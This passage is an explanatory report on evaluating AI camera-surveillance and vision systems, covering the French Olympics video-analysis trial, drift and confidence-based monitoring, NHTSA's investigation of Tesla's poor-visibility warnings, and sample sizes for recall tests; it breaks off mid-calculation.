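Only 21 of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts, or 8%, were useful. Of the total, 168 were technical false alarms, including 94 caused by station furniture and 35 by reflections, puddles and lighting. The other 102 (38%) were technically correct, but 81 of those were about cleaning equipment. SNCF had decided that buckets and brooms were irrelevant because they have no hidden contents, whereas a suitcase, an opaque bin bag or a gas bottle was worth checking. Each operator wrote its own rules on what counted as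 relevant, so SNCF's 38% doesn't necessarily mean the software worked better there than at RATP, where the figure was 22%. Some of RATP's 1,222 correct intrusion alerts may also have been about staff.

The two problems need different fixes. Better images, redrawn zones or a better model can reduce technical false alarms, but they won't stop alerts about a broom that really has been left unattended. For that, the operator can change what counts as an event, switch detection off during cleaning hours, or set a minimum time between alerts from the same zone. RATP chose a minimum of 30 seconds to avoid missing important events. At that setting, someone who stays in a forbidden zone for ten minutes can trigger about 20 correct alerts, which raises the measured precision even though the system has detected only one person. Operators also wanted a button to pause detection on a camera during works,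 but the software didn't have one.

The software sometimes reported people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. This is worse than a false alert caused by a puddle, because staff may respond by treating a person as a suspicious package. Both errors lower precision equally, so an impact assessment should count the ones involving people separately.

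### Checking the 80% figure

According to the committee's report, more than 80% of SNCF's 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, but this conflicts with SNCF's totals. At least 792 alerts would have to be correct. SNCF looked for four types of incident, and three of them can account for at most 109 of these alerts (102 abandoned objects, 5 gatherings and 2 crowd movements), so at least 683 must have been intrusions. But SNCF counted only 660 correct intrusion alerts across all six events in its totals, including the Olympics.

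Even if all 660 came from the Olympics, the total would be 769 correct alerts, or 78%. The true share would be lower if some came from other events. The two counts may use different units, with several alerts for one intruder counted separately in one and together in the other. Or someone may have subtracted the 168 false object alerts from 989 and treated the rest as correct, which gives 83% and would explain the figure, though this is a guess.

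The discrepancy may be only a few percentage points, and it doesn't change the view that intrusion detection worked fairly well. However, even a correct figure of 80% would include alerts about buckets and brooms. The discrepancy does show why a trial should publish one table with every event type, the dates covered and the unit of counting.

### Misses and the staged tests that didn't happen

The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for people to check samples of footage for misses, but only some operators did so, and only occasionally. They cited a lack of time and staff. As a result, the trial produced many figures for precision and almost none for recall.

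SNCF compared its incident reports with the software's alerts and found no reported incident of the relevant type on the cameras and dates in question. This is weak evidence, because incident reports leave out anything nobody noticed. SNCF also looked into serious crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024. None of the cameras set to measure density had a view of it, so the algorithm was not at fault, but passengers were no better protected than if it had missed the crowding.

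At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols entering the closed area. Committee members asked whether there had been any others, which the police had not checked. When they did, they found that those two were the only patrols there that day. Two patrols are too few to estimate recall, but this kind of check takes little effort because staff already enter forbidden zones for their work, and their schedules show when.

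The committee would have liked staff to stage events by leaving a bag, simulating the start of a fire or walking into a forbidden zone, and then check whether an alert arrived. This would have worked well for most of the eight types. RATP wanted to go further and simulate crowd movements with Wintics, but had no direct access to the company because the ministry managed the contract. Crowd movements are harder to stage safely, and a few dozen volunteers don't behave like a frightened crowd. Lack of time is a less convincing excuse for not staging abandoned bags and intrusions, since one person can stage dozens in an afternoon.

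### What improved in Cannes

Cannes used the software again later in 2024, at a music awards ceremony, a marathon and a Christmas market. At the festival in May, its weapon detection had reacted to outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, and had missed some guns that police officers carried close to their bodies. At the Christmas market, it detected the weapons of soldiers on patrol and a toy gun won at a fairground stall. It still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons.

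The Comité d'évaluation attributes the improvement to lower cameras, better settings and easier relations with Videtics. The market also lasted long enough to adjust the settings and see the effect, whereas the marathon was over in hours. Nobody trained the algorithm on footage from Cannes, so a buyer should try moving cameras and redrawing zones before paying for a new model.

It isn't clear how much each change contributed, because Cannes made several at once and the market was a different scene from the festival. A soldier's rifle is also easier to see than a holstered pistol. The committee mentions that suppliers had improved their training in response to field problems and had installed some updates by the Olympics, so a better model may have helped too. Repeating the same staged tests in May and December, with the same replica gun in the same places, would have given a much clearer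 answer.

### How people read the results, and what followed

The committee called the software's operational value limited but real, and found that the trial as carried out did not infringe civil liberties. It left politicians to decide whether to end the system, extend it or make it permanent. In February 2025, senators Dumont and de La Gontrie reviewed the trial for the upper house in *Rapport d'information* (2025). The Sénat summary describes the results as too limited and patchy to justify either keeping or abandoning the system, and gives several reasons for an extension, including that all four users welcomed the technology. A report by the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, likewise calls the technology an interesting tool but says it was too early to judge it.

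The users' enthusiasm is understandable, because SNCF has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains and only a few dozen people to watch them. Even a system with many false alarms may point staff to things they would never have seen. But users notice useful alerts and rarely find out about misses, so their approval is weak evidence of high recall.

Critics doubted that operators would remain independent of the software. *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), issued by the human rights commission CNCDH just before the Games, warned that people tend to follow a computer's alerts. The trial's software showed operators which camera had triggered an alert and the type of event, but did not mark the part of the image that had caused it. SNCF preferred this because its staff had to examine the picture for themselves. RATP would have liked the marking, which could also have helped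 staff understand false alarms. Nobody appears to have compared the two designs, although a test with recorded alerts would be simple to run.

The government tried to extend the trial through a bill on transport security. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck out the extension because it was unrelated to the original bill, according to a later submission to the council by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). Parliament then extended the trial to 31 December 2027 with the 2030 Winter Olympics in mind. Entrevue's *Sécurité privée* dates this extension to March 2026, which would mean the trial had no legal basis for about a year.

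A second extension soon followed in a security law known as RIPOST. In the Senate debate, de La Gontrie said that the software did not work for crowd movements or weapons and was uneven for abandoned objects, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. This is close to the committee's findings, though harsher on weapons, where Cannes saw some improvement. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the software indispensable and said it had proved itself in several uses. The evidence partly supports him on intrusions, but little of it supports him on the other uses.

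The RIPOST law of 18 August 2026 extends the trial to the end of 2030 and opens it to buildings and other public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Authorisations for these sites last up to three months and are renewable. The interior minister must publish a list of the sites, but lawyers were still waiting for it in early October, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026). *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (Başhoruz, 2026) reported that the transport minister had mentioned the Gare du Nord, airports and the Marseille Saint-Charles station as possible sites.

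La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) argues that renewable authorisations could make the surveillance almost permanent and that repeated "experiments" are a way of introducing it gradually. The group also asks whether the evaluation committee will continue, which is the most important open question for judging how well the software works. Longer authorisations would remove one of the trial's most serious problems by giving operators time to set up cameras in all weathers and stage tests, but someone has to require them to do this.

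The law remains strict outside the trial. On 30 January 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, sided with the data protection authority CNIL against the city of Nice and ruled that no law allows the systematic analysis of images by algorithm, Clubic reported. Cannes had meanwhile turned to searching recordings. Montecarlonews' *Cannes sperimenta l’intelligenza artificiale per velocizzare le indagini video* (2026) describes a test planned for 23 January on up to 400 hours of footage, in which officers would type a description of a vehicle or someone's clothes. Searching recordings avoids large numbers of live alarms, but the software can still miss relevant footage, and officers see only the clips it returns.

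### A protocol for a site trial

The steps below would have avoided most of the French trial's faults. The station's numbers are invented, as before.

1. Start from the written performance claim. Add the result that would end the project and rules for awkward cases, such as whether an unattended broom counts.

2. Choose cameras that represent the whole site, including the highest, the darkest and the one with the worst network connection. Check that they can see the places where the event is likely to happen, which SNCF's density cameras could not at the Gare de Lyon. If the station tries 30 of its 300 cameras, its limit of 72 false alarms a day becomes about 7. If two suppliers are competing, run both on the same cameras.

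3. Continue the set-up until it has included rain, night, rush hour and any temporary furniture. With rain on one day in four, and each day independent of the last, a three-day set-up has a 42% chance of seeing no rain at all. For two weeks the chance is about 2%. Wet and dry days tend to come in runs, so the real chances of missing the rain are higher.

4. Freeze the settings before counting begins. If someone changes a threshold or the supplier updates the model, record the date and start a new count. Otherwise the trial measures a mixture of systems, and nobody can say which change helped.

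5. Keep the existing patrols. The software has not yet earned anyone's trust, and patrols also find events that it misses.

6. Stage events on every camera, by day and night, without telling the operators when. At the station, volunteers would go below the platform edge while no trains are running, some lying down, some in dark clothes and some using wheelchairs. For dangerous crowding, lower the density threshold for a few days until an ordinary rush hour should trigger it, then compare the alerts with a count made by people.

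7. Compare the alerts with work permits and patrol schedules, and have people watch samples of the footage in full to look for other misses.

8. Sort every alert into useful, correct but not useful, or wrong, and note the cause. Give repeated alerts about one event the same number, so that alerts and events can be counted separately.

9. Cause some faults on purpose. Turn a camera by five degrees, cut its data rate, cover its lens, and record how long it takes before someone notices.

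10. Record when each alert reached the operator, when the operator looked at it and what happened next, including whether staff already knew about the event. Stop the trial or reduce the number of cameras if alerts go unanswered, as nearly a third did at the Cannes festival.

11. Have someone other than the supplier or the project's managers publish the counts for each event type, camera group and kind of weather, with the dates and the number of staged events, and check that the parts add up to the total.

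## Watching a running system without labels

After the site trial, nobody checks most of the algorithm's output against what really happened. The invented station records 7,200 hours of video a day, far more than anyone will pay to have watched. Software can still measure proxy signals on all of it. These are quantities, such as image sharpness or model confidence, that engineers use to guess at performance without labels. Some reveal a fault within seconds, but none measures recall or precision directly.

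### Camera health

The simplest signals show whether a camera is delivering a usable picture of the right place. Software can detect dropped frames using only a counter. A camera running at 25 frames a second should deliver 250 frames in ten seconds, so the software can report a fault if fewer than 200 arrive. In the French trial, this check would have flagged the 4G cameras that delivered too few frames.

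A frozen picture can arrive at the full frame rate, so it needs a separate check. Sensor noise makes successive live frames differ slightly, so the software can report a fault when frames stay identical. It should wait more than a few seconds before doing so, because heavy compression can make a still scene look identical for that long.

The software can check for a blocked lens by storing a picture of the normal view and looking for the same edges, such as those of the rails and pillars, in the current one. If most of them are missing, something may be covering the lens, or the lights may be off. The stored picture can also help find a camera that someone has knocked, because the software can look for the displacement that best lines up the old and new edges. Turning a camera by an angle $\theta$ moves the middle of the picture by about $f\tan\theta$ pixels. The station camera has a focal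 length of 1,150 pixels, so the 3 degrees allowed by the performance claim moves the picture by about 60 pixels. At a distance of 20 metres, this moves the detection zone by about a metre, which may put part of the platform inside it.

Focus is harder to check. A common measure starts by comparing each pixel's brightness $I$ with its four neighbours:

$$L(x,y) = I(x+1,y) + I(x-1,y) + I(x,y+1) + I(x,y-1) - 4I(x,y)$$

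Sharp edges produce large positive and negative values of $L$, so its variance over the picture is high. Blur and fog both lower the variance. With visibility of 200 metres, objects 100 metres away keep 22% of their contrast, and the variance in that part of the picture falls to about 5% of its clear-day value, even with perfect focus. Noise raises the variance, so a badly focused camera may pass the check at night. If forty outdoor cameras lose sharpness in the same hour, the cause is probably the weather, but if only one does, somebody should check its lens.

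Health checks raise false alarms too. If the station checks each camera once an hour and one check in 1,000 wrongly reports a fault, staff will get about seven needless repair requests a day. Requiring three failures in a row would remove most of them but delay the report of a real fault by two hours. A covered lens needs a quicker response, so the check for one should run every few seconds.

A buyer should ask for these checks before the more elaborate monitoring described below, because they are cheap and usually show what needs repair. But the algorithm can still fail when the camera passes all of them, for example on a sharp, well-aimed picture of people under umbrellas.

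### Comparing images with a reference period

Drift detection compares recent images with those from a reference period when the algorithm performed acceptably. The software first turns each image into numbers, such as its average brightness or the features that a neural network computes just before its final classification. A statistical test then compares the numbers from the two periods.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

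$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x) \right|$$

If 30% of the reference windows and 55% of today's windows are darker than a certain level, the gap at that level is 0.25. With 1,000 windows in each set, a gap above about 0.06 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With the station's 2,592,000 windows a day, that 5% limit falls to about 0.001. Almost any two days differ by more than that, so the test would raise an alarm almost every day. The calculated limit is also too low because neighbouring windows resemble each other.

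Testing many features adds false alarms. If a network produces 512 features per image and each is tested at the 5% level, about 26 will be flagged by chance even when nothing has changed. The station's engineers could correct for the number of tests, but they would do better to measure how much ordinary days differ from one another and set the limit above that. They should also compare similar periods, such as a December rush hour with earlier December rush hours. A newly installed system has no earlier December data, so its first winter will probably set off alarms.

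A test that needs fewer images can detect a shift sooner. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried three free software tools on aerial photographs. They trained three image classifiers on one collection and tested them on two others, where accuracy fell from about 98% to between 84% and 93%. Two of the tools compared batches of 16, 32 or 64 photographs with the reference set. Larger batches generally made the shift easier to detect, but the Cramér-von Mises test did well even with 16.

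For a single station camera, 64 windows take nearly 11 minutes to collect. Almansour and Tonguz excluded this wait from their speed measurements because it depends on the application. The station could fill a batch in ten seconds by combining images from all 300 cameras, but one bad camera would then contribute only one image in 300. The study's detection rate counts only shifted batches, so a tool that raised an alarm on every batch would score 100%. A buyer should also run the tool on ordinary days and count its false alarms.

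The third tool judged each photograph separately, which avoids the wait but worked much less well. When set to classify 95% of either the familiar or the shifted photographs correctly, its methods misclassified 83–88% of the other kind.

### Large shifts with little loss of accuracy

Even a reliable drift alarm does not show whether the shift is harmful. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) studied this problem with microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. The model it tested, PathGen-CLIP, compares an image with written descriptions of tumour and normal tissue and chooses the closer match. It had not been trained on images from these hospitals.

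Three hospitals that shared a type of scanner served as the reference, and the other two each used a different type. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each outside hospital, with half of the images showing tumours. They divided each batch's shift score by the average score of batches from the reference hospitals, so a result of 1 means ordinary variation. MMD and Wasserstein distance, two of their measures, compare whole distributions of features. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the centre of the reference features, scaled by how much those features normally vary.

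| Result | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMD and Wasserstein distance | About 25 times ordinary variation | About 25 times ordinary variation |
| Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUC | Fell by about 0.25 | Rose by 0.03 to 0.05 |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen tumour image a higher tumour score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. A fall of 0.25 is half the gap between a perfect model and guessing. Hospital 5 had twice the Mahalanobis distance of hospital 4, yet the model did slightly better there than at the reference hospitals. A new scanner can make tumours easier or harder to recognise, and either change raises the shift score.

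The forty batches come from only two outside hospitals, too few to show how often large shifts are harmless. The ratios are probably inflated too, because the batches used to measure ordinary variation came from the same pool of images as the reference. Month-to-month differences would have increased that variation. Still, one hospital had a large shift with no loss of accuracy, so a shift alarm alone doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

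On one of the new collections of aerial photographs, the smallest classifier in the study by Almansour and Tonguz lost 14 percentage points of accuracy and the best one lost 7. The change in the photographs was the same for both classifiers, so no measure based on the photographs alone could have predicted both losses.

The opposite error, a serious loss of accuracy with no drift alarm, is likely when events are rare. Suppose every intruder at the station began wearing grey clothes that the algorithm couldn't detect. Recall would fall to zero, but only 20 of the day's 2,592,000 windows would change. That could alter $D$ by at most 0.000008, less than a hundredth of the limit that triggers an alarm.

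*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the correlation between drift measures and real performance loss as weak, citing earlier work. It notes that engineers use these measures anyway because labels arrive late or never. Using them seems reasonable as long as an alarm only prompts someone to investigate. Retraining after every alarm would have meant changing the model at hospital 5, where it was working well.

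### Confidence scores and alert counts

Signals from the algorithm's output are more directly related to its performance. The number of alerts is the easiest to monitor. The invented station expects 44 on a dry day. If alerts are independent of one another and the count varies only by chance, it would fall between about 31 and 57 on most dry days. The 277 alerts on a rainy day would stand out.

A fall in recall is much harder to see. If recall dropped from 90% to 45%, the station would get 9 correct alerts and 26 false ones, and the total of 35 would still be within the normal range. The engineers would need about five days of counts to distinguish the drop clearly from chance, during which the algorithm would miss about 45 more intrusions than usual. A fence that halved the number of intrusions would also reduce the count to 35. If the same fault also added nine false alarms a day, the total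 would stay at 44 while precision fell from 41% to about 20%.

Confidence scores give more detail. At hospital 4, where the pathology model did badly, its tumour probabilities clustered around 50%, so it barely distinguished between the two descriptions. At hospital 5, the probabilities were well separated. Guan and Zhou built an indicator from these changes in confidence and report that it closely tracks the loss of performance. This is encouraging, but the evidence again comes from one dataset and two outside hospitals.

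Confidence is harder to monitor in object detectors, because a detector scores only the boxes it draws, whereas a classifier scores every image. If a detector misses a person in fog, it may draw no box, which leaves no low score to reveal the miss. Average confidence can even rise, because the distant people who are hard to detect no longer get boxes and drop out of the average.

The station could check the cameras against independent measurements, such as the number of people passing through its ticket gates. If the gates count 2,000 people in an hour and the cameras count 900, something needs checking, even though neither number is exact. The gates can't detect someone on the track, but a light beam along part of the platform edge could. These sensors also make mistakes, but fog on a camera lens doesn't affect them.

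### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods use confidence scores to estimate accuracy. The simplest takes their average. This works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that the algorithm is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. But an algorithm calibrated on its test data may not be calibrated on the data it processes later. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared many methods and found that the quality of confidence estimates consistently fell as the data became less like the training data.

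In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that doesn't require calibrated scores. It uses labelled data once to choose a cut-off, then counts how many new scores exceed it.

Suppose the invented station has another algorithm, which classifies rush-hour windows as crowded or not crowded, and about half are crowded. An intrusion detector would be a poor candidate because nearly all its windows are empty and its accuracy is always close to 100%. People label 1,000 rush-hour windows, and the crowding algorithm gets 900 right. The engineers set the cut-off at a confidence score that exactly 900 of these windows exceed. A month later, they run the algorithm on 1,000 new windows without labels. If 700 exceed the cut-off, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

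The 900 windows above the cut-off don't have to be the 900 that the algorithm got right. The method only requires the errors on the two sides to cancel out:

$$\text{true accuracy} - \text{estimate} = \frac{\text{right below the cut-off} - \text{wrong above it}}{\text{number of windows}}$$

Here are three invented sets of 1,000 windows.

| Windows | Above cut-off, right | Above cut-off, wrong | Below cut-off, right | Below cut-off, wrong | Estimate | True accuracy |
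| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled reference | 850 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| Dim lighting | 660 | 40 | 40 | 260 | 70% | 70% |
| Umbrellas on an open platform | 600 | 350 | 20 | 30 | 95% | 62% |

In dim light, the algorithm is less confident in the windows it gets wrong, so the accuracy estimate is correct. When umbrellas hide people's heads, the algorithm confidently reports a full platform as not crowded, so the estimate rises to 95% while true accuracy falls to 62%. Collecting more windows would reduce the error due to chance, which is about 3 percentage points for the estimate of 70% with 1,000 independent windows, but it wouldn't reduce the 33-point error caused by the umbrellas.

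In tests on several image collections, Garg and colleagues found their method two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. They also proved that no method can estimate accuracy in general without assumptions about the shift. The station's engineers can't check those assumptions from unlabelled video, because they can't tell from the windows alone whether the confident answers are wrong.

Another approach, importance weighting, assumes that the mix of conditions has changed but each condition is as hard as before. Suppose the crowding algorithm is right 95% of the time in dry weather and 70% in rain. If 20% of the reference windows were rainy, overall accuracy was 90%. If half of the new windows are rainy, the estimate falls to 82.5%. But if the "rain" is grease on the lens, the 70% figure may be wrong, and so may the estimate.

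Leest and colleagues measured this kind of mistake using customer records from a music streaming service. Their model predicted which users would cancel. They simulated a real change in behaviour, in which users listened less, and a data fault, in which the system wrongly recorded zero activity for half the users. Besides importance weighting, they tried optimal transport, which assumes that the records have changed but the users have not. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score.

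| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when it assumed the right cause, but did worse than assuming no change when it assumed the wrong one or when both causes were present. The data were business records with simulated faults, so the numbers don't apply to cameras, but the same problem arises with cameras because a dark image may mean that night has fallen or that a lens is dirty. Camera health records help engineers tell the two apart, which is another reason to collect them first.

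No proxy signal can detect a concept shift, such as a new rule that lets maintenance staff cross the tracks at night. Detecting one requires people to label some recent video, so a low accuracy estimate is best treated as a reason to label some soon.

### Tesla's warning system for poor visibility

Cars with driver assistance need to detect poor camera vision within seconds. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises, and relies on cameras alone to detect the road and other traffic. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and developed a "degradation detection system" that is meant to recognise when something impairs the cameras' view and warn the driver.

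The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating FSD on 17 October 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four cars using FSD had crashed in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

By the time NHTSA finished this preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency alleges that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions with late or missing warnings. In each of these, the agency says, FSD lost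 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late warning may be little better than none. A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour towards a stationary vehicle needs about 113 metres to stop if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly on a dry road. The warning therefore has to arrive at least 3.7 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle, and earlier if the driver was not watching the road.

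The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report to the regulator, NHTSA, on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the warning system the next day. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, a strongly critical article, presents this as evidence that Tesla acted only after it had to report the death. The dates fit that interpretation, but NHTSA doesn't say why Tesla began the work then. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

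Tesla's analysis concluded that if the cars had had the update, it "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, not that it would have prevented them. The conclusion also suggests that Tesla saw no likely effect on the other six, but the published documents do not explain how the company reached it.

The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period, but doesn't claim that Tesla hid crashes deliberately. Even a complete list of crashes would not be enough to calculate the warning system's miss rate, because it would leave out every time the cameras lost their view and the driver took over safely, with or without a warning.

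NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on the same day in March. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, compared with 2,410,002 in the preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. The agency is now concerned about the updated warning system as well as the original one. An engineering analysis involves more detailed technical work and often comes before a recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found a defect.

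#### Tesla's position

Tesla says that FSD requires drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters. This defence is relevant because drivers can often see low sun or dust across the road, but a driver looking through a clean windscreen may not know that glare has blinded a camera.

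Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended removing radar by saying that vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than useful information, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Two sensors can disagree, and the software then has to decide which one to trust. But dust affects radar much less than it affects cameras, so radar can detect a vehicle in a dust cloud that a camera may record as an empty road. Without a second kind of sensor, the warning system has to find the fault in the same images that misled the driving software. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results behind this claim.

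Tesla also defends FSD more broadly by citing its crash record. Cars with FSD engaged travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between crashes serious enough to deploy an airbag, according to company figures in Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). Tesla compares this with its estimate of 699,000 miles for the average US car. A fairer comparison is with Teslas that people drove themselves with safety features such as automatic emergency braking, which travelled about 2.1 million miles between such crashes. FSD's figure is still about 2.5 times as high. But drivers may switch FSD off in bad weather, which would leave the hardest miles in the other group. An average over all driving also can't show whether the warning works in fog, just as the station's overall recall hid what happened at night.

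#### What the regulator asked for next

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asked for much of the evidence an outside evaluator would want. It requested counts of correct warnings, false warnings, misses and correct non-warnings for two versions of the warning system, along with the thresholds and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

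NHTSA wants to know why a 2024 update changed Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers learn to ignore a warning that sounds too often, so there may be a good reason, but a quieter alert may also be easier to miss. The agency asked for any studies of the effect on drivers, and for the trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

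Other questions concern what Tesla tells its customers. The company's website says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. Yet the letter quotes a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one from Musk saying it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asked whether each statement matches what the system can do. The posts put no limits on the operating conditions, even though the warning system exists because the cameras have limits.

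Tesla had to reply by 12 August 2026 unless it requested an extension at least five business days before then. No public answer, recall or closure of the case appears to have followed. On 21 November, Tesla announced the first release of version 15 of the software to early-access drivers, claiming a 25-fold improvement in "critical interventions" and better control of speed in bad weather, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Those claims are about how the car drives, not how often and how early it warns, which is what the regulator asked about. Electrek reports that NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

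## Re-testing with labels: how many cases and how often

A site trial includes a labelled evaluation, in which people check the algorithm's output against what happened. The result goes out of date as the seasons, cameras and software change, and proxy signals can't replace a labelled evaluation.

Most of the work in repeating the evaluation is finding misses, because a miss leaves no alert and somebody has to look for it. False alarms are easy to count, because each alert reaches an operator, who finds out whether it is real by answering it. At the invented station, one dry day gives 18 correct alerts out of 44, which puts precision between 28% and 56% with 95% confidence. A week at the same rate narrows the range to 36% to 46%.

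### Why random sampling doesn't find misses

The obvious approach is to watch a random sample of the video. The station's algorithm misses 2 intrusions a day, each one window long, among 2,592,000 windows. In a sample of 10,000 windows, which is nearly 28 hours of video, the expected number of misses is

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{2}{2{,}592{,}000} = 0.0077$$

A team that watched a new sample every day would find a miss about once every 130 days. Finding no misses is also weak evidence that the algorithm works. If a sample of $n$ windows contains no misses, the true share of missed windows could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 windows, that allows up to 778 missed windows a day, so the team can't tell from the sample whether the algorithm misses 2 intrusions or all 20.

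Random sampling works for common events. If half of the rush-hour windows show a crowded platform, a sample of 1,000 windows contains about 500 examples.

### Better ways to find misses

Staged events, which the French evaluation committee wanted, remove the need to search for events because staff know when each one happens. But volunteers may not behave like real intruders. The station can only stage intrusions when no trains are running, so most will happen at night on an empty track, whereas a real intruder may climb down at rush hour behind a crowd.

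A second method uses the scores of windows that produced no alert, which the system has to store for this purpose. A window that scores just below the alert threshold is much more likely to contain a miss than an average window, so people label many of those and few of the rest. To correct for the uneven sampling, they count each miss they find $1/\pi$ times, where $\pi$ is that window's chance of being in the sample:

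$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_{\text{misses found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose 30 days of the station's video contain 60 misses, with 45 among the 60,000 windows just below the threshold and 15 among the other 77.7 million. Staff label 12,000 windows from each group. In the first group they can expect to find 9 misses, each counted 5 times, for a correct total of 45. In the second they will almost certainly find none. With those results, they would estimate recall at 540/585, or 92%, when it is really 90%. If they did find one miss in the second group, it would count as 6,475. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but that is little help to a station that does this only once. The estimate is also least reliable when the detector draws no box around a person, as can happen in fog, because those misses fall into the second group.

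Staff can use a second sensor, such as a light beam along the platform edge, to choose which clips to watch. They confirm that a person crossed the beam, then check whether the algorithm raised an alert. The share of confirmed crossings that raised an alert is an accurate estimate of the algorithm's detection rate if the two sensors miss people for unrelated reasons. In the invented figures below, the beam is too high to detect anyone crawling, and the algorithm also has trouble detecting them, so the estimate is too high.

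| Intrusions over 10 days | Total | Beam detects | Algorithm detects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upright | 160 | 160 | 152 |
| Crawling | 40 | 0 | 28 |

The algorithm detects 180 of the 200 intruders, or 90%. It detects 95% of the 160 that the beam found, so staff who relied on the beam would overestimate recall.

Incident records take little work to collect, but they include only what somebody noticed, and some exist only because the algorithm raised an alert. Suppose the algorithm detects 18 of 20 intrusions, so its recall is 90%. If its alerts put all 18 in the log and train drivers report one of the 2 it missed, recall appears to be 18/19, or 95%. Staff should therefore count only records that began without an alert. If drivers notice half of all intrusions, whether or not the algorithm detects them, about 9 of their 10 reports will have a matching alert, which gives the correct 90%.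 But drivers and the algorithm probably both notice more by day than at night, so this estimate will probably still be too high.

Staged events are the best basis for regular tests because the station can choose how many to hold and under what conditions. The beam and the drivers' reports can reveal kinds of intrusion that nobody thought to stage.

### How many events a test needs

If the algorithm detects 90 of 100 staged intrusions, its true recall may be somewhat higher or lower than 90%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range:

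$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the measured recall, $n$ is the number of events, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 90 detections out of 100 events, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. The station's claim requires recall of at least 85%, so this result doesn't show that the algorithm meets it. With 180 detections out of 200, the interval starts just above 85%.

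The claim also requires 85% recall in rain, at night and for each group of people. If only 25 of the staged intrusions were in rain and the algorithm detected 22, its recall in rain could be from 70% to 96%. One staged intrusion can count towards several requirements, such as when a wheelchair user takes part on a wet night, but the rarest combination still determines the size of the test.

These intervals assume that each event is independent of the others. Ten intrusions in front of the same camera share its angle and lighting, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If $m$ events take place at each camera and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the test is worth only

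$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent events. With 10 events at each of 10 cameras and a correlation of 0.2, 100 events are worth about 36, and the interval widens to between 76% and 96%. Using more cameras with fewer events at each costs little and narrows the range.

Detecting a decline needs a different calculation. Suppose recall was known to be $p_0$ and may have fallen to $p_1$. The number of events required is about

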